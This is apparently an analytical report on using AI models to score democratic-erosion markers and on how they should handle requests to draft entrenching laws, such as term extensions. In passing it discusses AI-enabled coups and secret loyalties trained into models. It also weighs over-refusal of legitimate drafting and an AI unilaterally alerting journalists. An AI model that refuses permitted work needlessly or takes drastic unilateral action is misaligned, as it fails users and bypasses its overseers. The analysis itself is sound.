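The party-swap test can miss sycophancy. Suppose a model rates Democrats as eroding norms when the user is a Republican, and Republicans as eroding them when the user is a Democrat. With no information about the user, it might score both parties alike and pass, even though its verdicts on the same facts change with the user's party. A better test would vary the user as well as the party being judged. With two parties and three users (a Republican, a Democrat and someone unidentified), each marker would have six average scores, which would be nearly equal for a consistent model.

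The size of the problem probably depends on the task. The added sentence in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment asked for the model's view on matters of opinion, which have no factual answer. Abboud and colleagues told models the user's nationality and found an average shift toward the user's country of only 0.03 to 0.12 points. Scoring a written account against a fixed marker is more like their legal tasks than an opinion survey, so the shift may also be modest when models apply the markers.

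### Models as judges of democracy

*Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) also tested whether models can do the work of the experts who rate democracies. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 received the same questions and answer scales that V-Dem gives its experts. They rated 171 countries on 54 indicators for 2023, such as whether the media are biased against the opposition.

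Both models' ratings broadly tracked the experts' ratings, with average correlations of 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. But GPT-4o rated about 80 percent of countries as less democratic than the experts did, by 0.28 points on average on scales of around four or five steps. Llama rated 97 percent of countries as more democratic, by 0.5 points. Both models differed most from the experts on countries where the experts disagreed with each other. Averaging the two models' ratings reduced the difference to about 0.1, but only because the models differed from the experts in opposite directions. If both had rated countries lower than the experts did, their average would have been lower too, and a user seldom knows a model's tendency in advance.

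These biases would affect the markers even though they are not partisan. A model biased toward pessimism would score most changes too high, whichever party made them, so it would pass every swap test and still produce many false alarms.

High agreement with V-Dem may also exaggerate how well a model can recognize erosion. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 53 of the indicators, and every model did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. If 95 of 100 ratings stay the same from one year to the next, a model that repeats last year's ratings will get 95 right but miss all five changes, and the markers are meant to detect change. The newer models may also have seen the published ratings in training, in which case some of their agreement comes from memory.

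Models' ratings of press freedom are distorted in a different way. Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, asked six models to rate 180 countries and compared the answers with an expert index from Reporters Without Borders. DeepSeek rated 71 percent of the countries below the index, ChatGPT rated 97 percent below it, and the other models fell in between. The article's abstract, however, gives the top figure as 93 percent. The underrating was worst for the freest countries. Five of the six models also favored the country they came from. DeepSeek rated China almost 20 points above the index on a 100-point scale.

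Loaiza and colleagues suggest that a free press publishes a great deal of criticism of its own government and of threats to journalists, which ends up in the models' training text, while censored countries produce much less of it. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, and it matters for judging change. Suppose a country's press freedom falls from 80 to 50. A model that wrongly scores the starting point at 60 but scores the endpoint correctly will calculate a loss of 10 points instead of 30. Giving the model dated evidence about conditions before and after the change would make it depend less on the country's reputation.

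None of these studies tests the four markers, and a limited search found none that does. Many of the models studied are at least a generation old. The studies show which errors to look for and how to measure them, but not how often a current model would score a court reform differently for Republicans and Democrats.

### Which markers need the most judgment

Weidmann and colleagues distinguish tasks by whether the coder receives the relevant material and by how much interpretation the task requires. Rating a democracy is hard on both counts, because nobody supplies the material and the questions are vague. A written account of a single change supplies the material, but some markers still require much more interpretation than others.

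| Marker | Close to fact | Needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals opposed | How each party voted | Whether a party is a real rival and was free to object |
| Hard to undo | The majority needed for repeal | Whether the losing side could still win that majority |
| Helps its makers | Who gains extra years in office or seats | How large the gain is compared with what would have happened otherwise |
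| Weakens a check | Which powers or posts an institution loses | Whether the institution was really restraining the government |

Even a vote count needs some interpretation, as the unanimous votes in Djibouti and Mexico showed. A model can settle most such questions from seat totals and election results, which people on both sides can check.

It is much harder to establish whether a court was already captured, as Cambodia's was. The evidence consists of appointments, past rulings and how the judges might have ruled in cases that never reached them. Each party will describe the court differently, and a model has learned from both descriptions in whatever proportion they appeared in its training text.

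The markers that a model could score most reliably are the least informative. In the twelve cases in the earlier table, opposition from rivals barely separated erosion from legitimate change. The best results came from checking both whether a change helps its makers stay in power and whether it damages something voters need in order to replace them, and both questions take a good deal of judgment. Limiting a model to vote counts and repeal thresholds would make its scores more consistent but less useful.

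A model can reduce the problem by breaking a judgment into smaller claims. When assessing whether a court has been captured, it can list who appointed each judge, how many recent rulings went against the government on important matters, and whether any judge lost a post afterwards. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion can then find the step where the disagreement begins. Applying the party-swap test to each step separately also makes a bias easier to locate.

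### Can neutrality be approximated?

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that full political neutrality is impossible for an AI system but that developers can approximate it. The markers give good reasons to accept the first claim. Someone has to decide which changes to examine, what counts as a check and how to describe the facts, and no set of choices is acceptable to everyone. The markers also rest on the assumption that voters should be able to remove their government. A person who thinks that a revolutionary party or a hereditary ruler should govern permanently will reject that assumption and every verdict based on it.

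A skeptic could object that calling a system approximately neutral gives its opinions an authority they don't deserve. The objection is fair against general claims of neutrality but weaker against a specific, measured claim, for example that swapping the parties changes a model's scores by an average of 0.1 points across 200 cases, about as much as rewording the cases does. Other people can repeat that measurement with their own cases, and a developer who reduces the gap from 0.4 to 0.1 has made progress even though the gap is not zero.

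These tests measure only some parts of neutrality. The swap test measures consistency between parties, varying the asker measures sycophancy, and comparing accounts by supporters and opponents measures sensitivity to the choice of facts. No similar test can show whether the markers are the right ones. People who disagree about that can still apply two sets of markers to the same past cases, compare the results, and see which party each set flags more often.

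## What should an AI system do when the markers point to erosion?

An AI system that scores a law for a researcher only has to get the score right. If someone asks the same system to write the law, defend it in a speech or plan its passage through parliament, the system's developer has to decide how the score should affect the answer. Three large developers have published rules that bear on such requests, though they did not write them with the four markers in mind.

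### What the developers' rules cover

The most detailed rules are in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is used in training them. As of June 2026, Claude is to judge an attempt to gain or use power mainly by its process, accountability and transparency. Process means whether the method is fair, such as winning an election, or involves fraud or evading constitutional limits. Accountability means whether elections, courts and a free press can still restrain whoever holds the power. Transparency means whether the action is done openly. Claude should also weigh how much power is at stake, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the action is broadly beneficial and most of the people affected would endorse it.

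| Marker | Closest idea in Anthropic's rules | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Helps its makers | A warning about powerful people "entrenching their position" | Anthropic's main questions concern how people gain power, while the marker concerns who gains from a change. |
| Weakens a check | Accountability | Accountability describes the checks that exist now, while the marker compares them with the checks before the change. |
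| Hard to undo | Reversibility | Almost none. Anthropic also mentions near-permanent entrenchment. |
| Rivals opposed | Endorsement by the people affected | Anthropic's version can include citizens whom no party represents. |

None of the four markers covers process or transparency. A marker for process would have caught few of the term-limit evasions in Versteeg and colleagues' survey, because every president in it used arguably lawful procedures. Transparency would be a more useful addition, since outsiders have reason to be suspicious when a government hides a provision or rushes it through.

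Anthropic also recognizes that entrenchment can be lawful. It warns that laws could change in ways that make harmful concentrations of power more likely, and it tells Claude that support for checks and balances need not depend on what the law requires. But protecting those checks is one consideration among many. The absolute ban covers only helping someone seize extreme and illegitimate control, and Anthropic reminds Claude that ordinary politics includes many legitimate ways of seeking advantage.

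The same document asks Claude to be even-handed, so that people across the political spectrum rightly see it as fair, and to use neutral terms and generally not volunteer political opinions. This conflicts with the concern about entrenchment when Claude is asked to help write a bill that would extend the ruling party's time in office by postponing an election. The bill's supporters may hear an unsolicited opinion if Claude points out the postponement, but if Claude doesn't mention it, it helps write the bill while leaving out the most important fact about it.

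An AI system can reduce the conflict by using neutral wording, stating the fact that "the bill moves the next election from 2028 to 2030" rather than making the judgment that it is a "power grab." Some conflict remains because the system still chooses whether to volunteer that fact, and a party that proposes such bills more often will hear it more often. Anthropic's word "rightly" matters here because neither a party's complaint of bias nor an equal division of blame shows whether the treatment was fair.

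OpenAI puts more weight on following instructions. On October 29, 2026, it reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, which is the foundation, limiting harm, being honest and open, respecting people's own choices, and acting with care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what OpenAI and developers allow.

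OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The updated Model Spec, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, adds that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". The model may still point out consequences that the user has overlooked.

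OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from the previous October, contains a promise closer to the markers. OpenAI said it would not allow anyone to use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes", and Mowshowitz reports that this group of promises has not changed. Cancelling an election seems to fit those words. However, the phrase appears beside exclusion and manipulation, and the promise is about how OpenAI will let people use its models. It gives a model no method for telling a self-serving election law from an ordinary one.

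Microsoft published a draft code for its models in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists the code's absolute restrictions, which include mass surveillance of civilians, large-scale manipulation and help with persecution, but not political entrenchment. For other requests, a model should weigh the likelihood, severity, scale and reversibility of harm. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model must fail a task rather than break a rule. Keeping AI under human control is a sensible aim, but it does not settle which humans should be in control. An obedient model benefits the government that deploys it, even if voters can no longer remove that government.

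Microsoft has not trained any model on the draft, and plans to publish a revised version by the end of 2026 and use it from 2027. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's answers may depart from its ideals, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports a similar admission from OpenAI. In tests of 16 models from six developers, *SpecEval* (2025) found inconsistencies of up to 20 percent between what developers had published and how their models behaved. Those tests came before the present rules, but they are still a reason not to assume that a model will always follow a written rule about entrenchment.

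### Why power grabs have needed many hands

Anthropic argues that people who seize or keep power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the new system and citizens to comply. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Advanced AI could remove the need for their cooperation by doing much of this work. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that such attempts have needed, and to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

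Suppose a government wants to secretly remove its opponents from the voter rolls, and the job takes 500 officials. If each independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist, the chance that all 500 cooperate and keep the secret is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. If AI does the work and only five people supervise it, that chance rises to 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. The real gap is probably smaller, because officials who fear the same police tend to comply together. But even a much smaller gap would make secret abuses easier.

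The argument is weaker when the entrenchment is lawful, because the law requires certain people to take part. Indiana's new map failed because 31 senators voted against it, and no AI system could have voted in their place. Lawful entrenchment also needs less labor. A bill that extends a term of office might take one lawyer an afternoon to write, so a model's refusal to write it causes little delay. Refusal matters more for large, continuous tasks, such as monitoring thousands of opposition activists.

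A model is also a different kind of check from a crowd of officials, because copies of one model usually behave alike, while 500 people will disagree about where to draw the line. Every copy will refuse if the model's training holds, but every copy will help if someone finds a wording that gets around it. A government can also switch to a more compliant model, or retrain one that anybody can download.

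### Coups and the limits of obeying the law

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, describes how a small group could exploit this change. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone inside a company could train a secret loyalty into a model that many institutions later use. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack. The report recommends that developers forbid models to assist coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions.

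These measures are best suited to plainly illegitimate seizures of power. The Forethought report also considers elected leaders who dismantle checks gradually, but a rule against helping with coups gives little guidance in those cases, because each step may look like normal government. A model checking for hidden loyalties would not flag an open request from a parliamentary majority. Sharing access to AI is more relevant, because an opposition party or an electoral commission with equally good AI could study a long bill as quickly as the government could write it.

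In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, much as the law expects soldiers and officials to do. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law whenever their users wanted. The proposal has an advantage over asking a model to judge legitimacy, because legislatures and courts set the standard rather than a private company, and both parties can look it up in advance.

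But a government that controls the legislature can change the law that the agents follow. El Salvador's assembly abolished term limits by amending the constitution, so a law-following agent would have had no reason to refuse. It would probably have helped with Zimbabwe's amendment too, even if the Constitutional Court eventually strikes it down, because legislators may lawfully propose a bill that turns out to be unconstitutional and others may lawfully draft it for them. The agent would become an obstacle later, if the court ruled against the government and an official asked for help ignoring the ruling.

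A breach of law is a good reason for an AI system to refuse firmly, because the legal standard is public and a court can correct mistakes about it. The markers can also be applied to lawful changes, but judgments based on them are disputed more often, so the system should respond more mildly when it relies on them.

### A request to lengthen the present term

Suppose an aide to a governing party asks an AI system to draft a bill lengthening the terms of the president and parliament from five years to seven, starting with the people now in office. The party has enough votes to pass it, there is no emergency, the extension has no end date and the opposition objects. The first two markers are clearly present, because the people making the change gain two years in office and voters lose an election in which they could have removed those people. As in Zimbabwe, repealing the change could not restore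 the lost election.

The system could respond in several ways.

| Response | If the bill is legitimate | If the bill erodes a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the law and how other countries set terms | The aide learns something useful. | The aide learns something useful, as a critic would. |
| Draft the bill without comment | The aide gets the bill. | The system helps and raises no concern. |
| Draft it, state its effect and add a version that starts with the next term | The aide reads a few extra lines. | The system helps, but the aide sees the main objection and a way to meet it. |
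| Decline the clause covering the present term and draft the rest | A person has to write that clause. | The system helps only with the part that doesn't serve the people in office. |
| Decline the whole subject | The aide gets no help with a respectable reform. | The aide gets no help, even with a harmless version. |
| Alert journalists or the opposition | The system betrays a user by mistake. | The public may learn of the plan, from a system that could not verify it. |

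Alerting outsiders is the easiest response to rule out. A model in a single conversation usually cannot check who the aide is, what the party has already announced or whether someone is trying to trick it. Anthropic tells Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to taking drastic action on its own, and OpenAI's 2025 rules prohibited models from acting as enforcers of law or morality. A bill also becomes public when parliament debates it, so its secrecy before then is little reason to make an exception and alert outsiders.

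Refusing to help with the subject at all is nearly as hard to defend. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because its answer works as a policy for all of them. Most people who ask for a bill to lengthen terms will be students, journalists, researchers or staff of another party, and a refusal would mainly affect them. Seven-year terms are also a reasonable idea if they start after the next election.

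An AI system should choose between drafting with a stated concern and declining one clause based on how often the alarm is wrong. In the earlier invented test, 18 of 26 alarms were false. A system that refused every flagged request would turn away 18 legitimate reforms to avoid helping with 8 harmful ones. If it instead added two accurate sentences to each draft, the 18 users with legitimate reforms would lose very little, and the 8 harmful drafts would include a plain statement of what they do.

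If the aide can easily find another drafter, refusal rarely stops either a harmful change or a legitimate one. If it changed the outcome once in 50 cases, it would stop an average of 0.16 harmful changes and 0.36 legitimate ones, while all 18 innocent users would still have reason to think the system was against them. Refusal could be defended on the ground that a cancelled election is much worse than a reform that someone has to draft by hand. That defense is stronger when the system's work is hard to replace, because refusal then has a real chance of preventing the harm.

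The aide's bill is a stronger case than the average alarm, since nobody disputes who gains or by how much. It also lacks the usual innocent explanations, such as those Britain's wartime Parliament had when it extended its own life one year at a time, in an emergency and with the consent of the rival parties. If nine in ten bills like the aide's erode a norm, declining the clause about the present term will be wrong only one time in ten. A developer could reasonably permit that refusal, on the view that a system should not take part in entrenchment even if someone else will. The error rates do not support refusing every court reform or voting law that scores high.

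For most flagged changes, the system should draft the text, state its effect in neutral words and supply an alternative that does not favor the people in office. For the aide, it could write the version that begins with the next term and say openly, before it starts, that it won't apply the change to the present one. Anthropic compares this to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop halfway through. Quietly producing a weak draft would be worse than either helping or refusing, because the aide could not tell that the system had held back.

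The aide's party should make no difference. Mowshowitz reproduces an example from the new Model Spec in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat later asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives both sides' arguments, while the bad one adopts the Democratic view without saying so. A model that warned only the aides of one party, or warned nobody whose party it could guess, would fail in the same way.

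Later requests could justify a firmer answer. If the aide asks for a speech in favor of the bill, the system can write it as openly persuasive work. But if the aide then asks for embarrassing private information about the judges who will hear the challenge, or for a list of protest organizers to detain, the system should refuse, because intimidation and persecution are wrong even if it has misjudged the bill.

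### Should a private company judge an elected government?

Voters chose the aide's party. If a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft declines to help with a lawful bill, an unelected private company has in effect passed judgment on a government. The company may also want something from that government, such as a contract or lighter regulation.

A dispute between Anthropic and the American military shows how seriously a government may take such limits. According to the Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*, Anthropic signed a $200 million defense contract but said it did not want its technology used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon directed that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

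On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld that designation 2 to 1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

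The appeals ruling was about military supply, not election law, and it did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise. But the majority's reasoning could extend to a model that declines to help with entrenchment, because a government could also call that refusal interference by a supplier. The governments most likely to trigger the markers would have the strongest motive to make that argument.

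Anthropic's constitution lets Claude refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that this constitution does not govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the military. Anthropic writes in the preface that the document covers only its general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it. If the article is right, refusal by Claude is weakest as a check in the military, where soldiers' refusals have mattered most, and a powerful customer can be exempt from a restraint that ordinary users face.

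Both criticisms arise because a company that writes the rules alone can impose too much on a government or waive the rules for one. Milder responses, such as a sentence about a bill's effect, reduce the first problem because elected politicians still make the decision and are free to ignore the sentence. Even a refusal is not a veto while other drafters are available, though it would come closer to one if a few companies supplied nearly all such work and adopted the same rule. Addressing the second problem requires the company to disclose which rules apply to government versions of its models and who can change them.

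Giving its model no guidance would not make a company neutral either. A model that helps every government with anything lawful is most useful to whoever can change the law, normally the party in power.

### When one model repeats the same mistake

Anthropic gives the scale of Claude's use as one reason for caution, because the same error can occur in many conversations at once. Suppose 1,000 legislative drafters each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly treating a certain kind of reform as entrenchment. If they judge independently, about 100 will get it wrong, and a reformer can easily find one of the other 900. If they all rely on one model with the same error rate, the average number of mistakes is still 100, but there is a 10 percent chance that all 1,000 drafters get it wrong together.

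The developer can at least correct a shared error everywhere at once. Researchers can also find it by repeating the same request, which they cannot do with 1,000 busy lawyers. But someone has to notice the error first, and a small party whose proposals keep attracting unfair warnings may struggle to get a large company's attention.

Differences between developers provide some protection against mistaken refusals. A reformer whom Claude refuses may get help from GPT, because OpenAI gives more weight to the user's instructions. But the same differences let a government that is really entrenching itself find a model that will help, which weakens the check that comes from needing many people's cooperation. Mild responses, such as adding a sentence that notes the concern, involve less of this trade-off. Such a sentence does limited damage even if it is added unnecessarily 1,000 times, and when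 it is justified it can inform people whose government would have met a refusal by finding another drafter.

### Would such a system protect yesterday's norms?

A language model learns from existing text, most of which describes established practice as normal. If a model had been trained on British political writing up to 1909, its training text would have included many books that treated the House of Lords' veto as part of the constitution. The model might well have described the Liberals' attack on the veto as a danger to checks and balances. In 1923, it could also have flagged passing over Lord Curzon as prime minister because he sat in the Lords as unprecedented.

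The danger increases when many people consult the same system. Reformers would see a warning each time they asked for a draft, while people defending the present rule would never need to ask for a draft. Models also stop learning at a certain date, so if a norm changes after training, a model may treat the change as a violation.

Doing nothing can also entrench incumbents. Tennessee's constitution required the legislature to redraw its districts every ten years, but legislators did not do so after 1901. As people moved to the cities, rural members kept seats they would have lost under updated maps, until the Supreme Court ruled in *Baker v. Carr* (1962) that courts could hear challenges to the districts. An AI system that examined only changes would have had nothing to flag for 60 years. It might then have flagged the reform, which shifted power between parties and regions over the objections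 of those who lost it.

The most important remedy is to judge a change by whether it makes the government easier or harder for voters to remove, and to ignore its novelty. The Parliament Act passes this test because it took power from members whom voters could not remove and made elections more frequent. Redrawing Tennessee's districts also passes. A model could apply the same test whenever someone asks it to defend an existing rule, so that it scrutinizes a refusal to reform as closely as a reform.

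People on all sides could find mistakes in the criteria, but only if the company publishes them in a form ordinary readers can use. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude and says it put precision ahead of accessibility. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in an article excerpted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argues that the company should then have produced a version for the public. A legislator would learn more about the markers from a short list of questions and a few dozen worked cases involving different parties than from general principles about legitimacy.

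Developers have also begun to ask the public what the rules should be. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, then changed parts of its Model Spec that respondents disagreed with. Microsoft held focus groups and opened its draft to comments for six weeks. This is better than a company deciding alone, but a worldwide sample of 1,000 includes few people from any one country's opposition. Respondents may also favor their own side, as they did in the experiments on democratic norms. A developer could guard against this by asking about rules with the parties' names swapped and inviting comments from the parties themselves.

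Timing matters for developers as it does for governments. A company that sets its criteria well before an election cannot be sure whose proposals they will affect, but if it rewrites them during a dispute over a particular bill, one side will suspect that it chose the criteria to get the result it wanted. Regular revision, perhaps once a year, would keep the criteria up to date with changing norms without giving the company an excuse to react to each controversy. OpenAI already publishes a log of changes to its Model Spec, which makes it easier to spot a quiet concession to a government.

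Each revision of the criteria could start from the system's past warnings. Reviewers with different politics would look up the effects of the laws it flagged and of a sample of those it did not flag. If most of the flagged court reforms had left judges free to rule against the government, the company would narrow the criterion for court reforms. It would broaden the criteria if several governments had avoided a warning by making the same harmful change in small steps.
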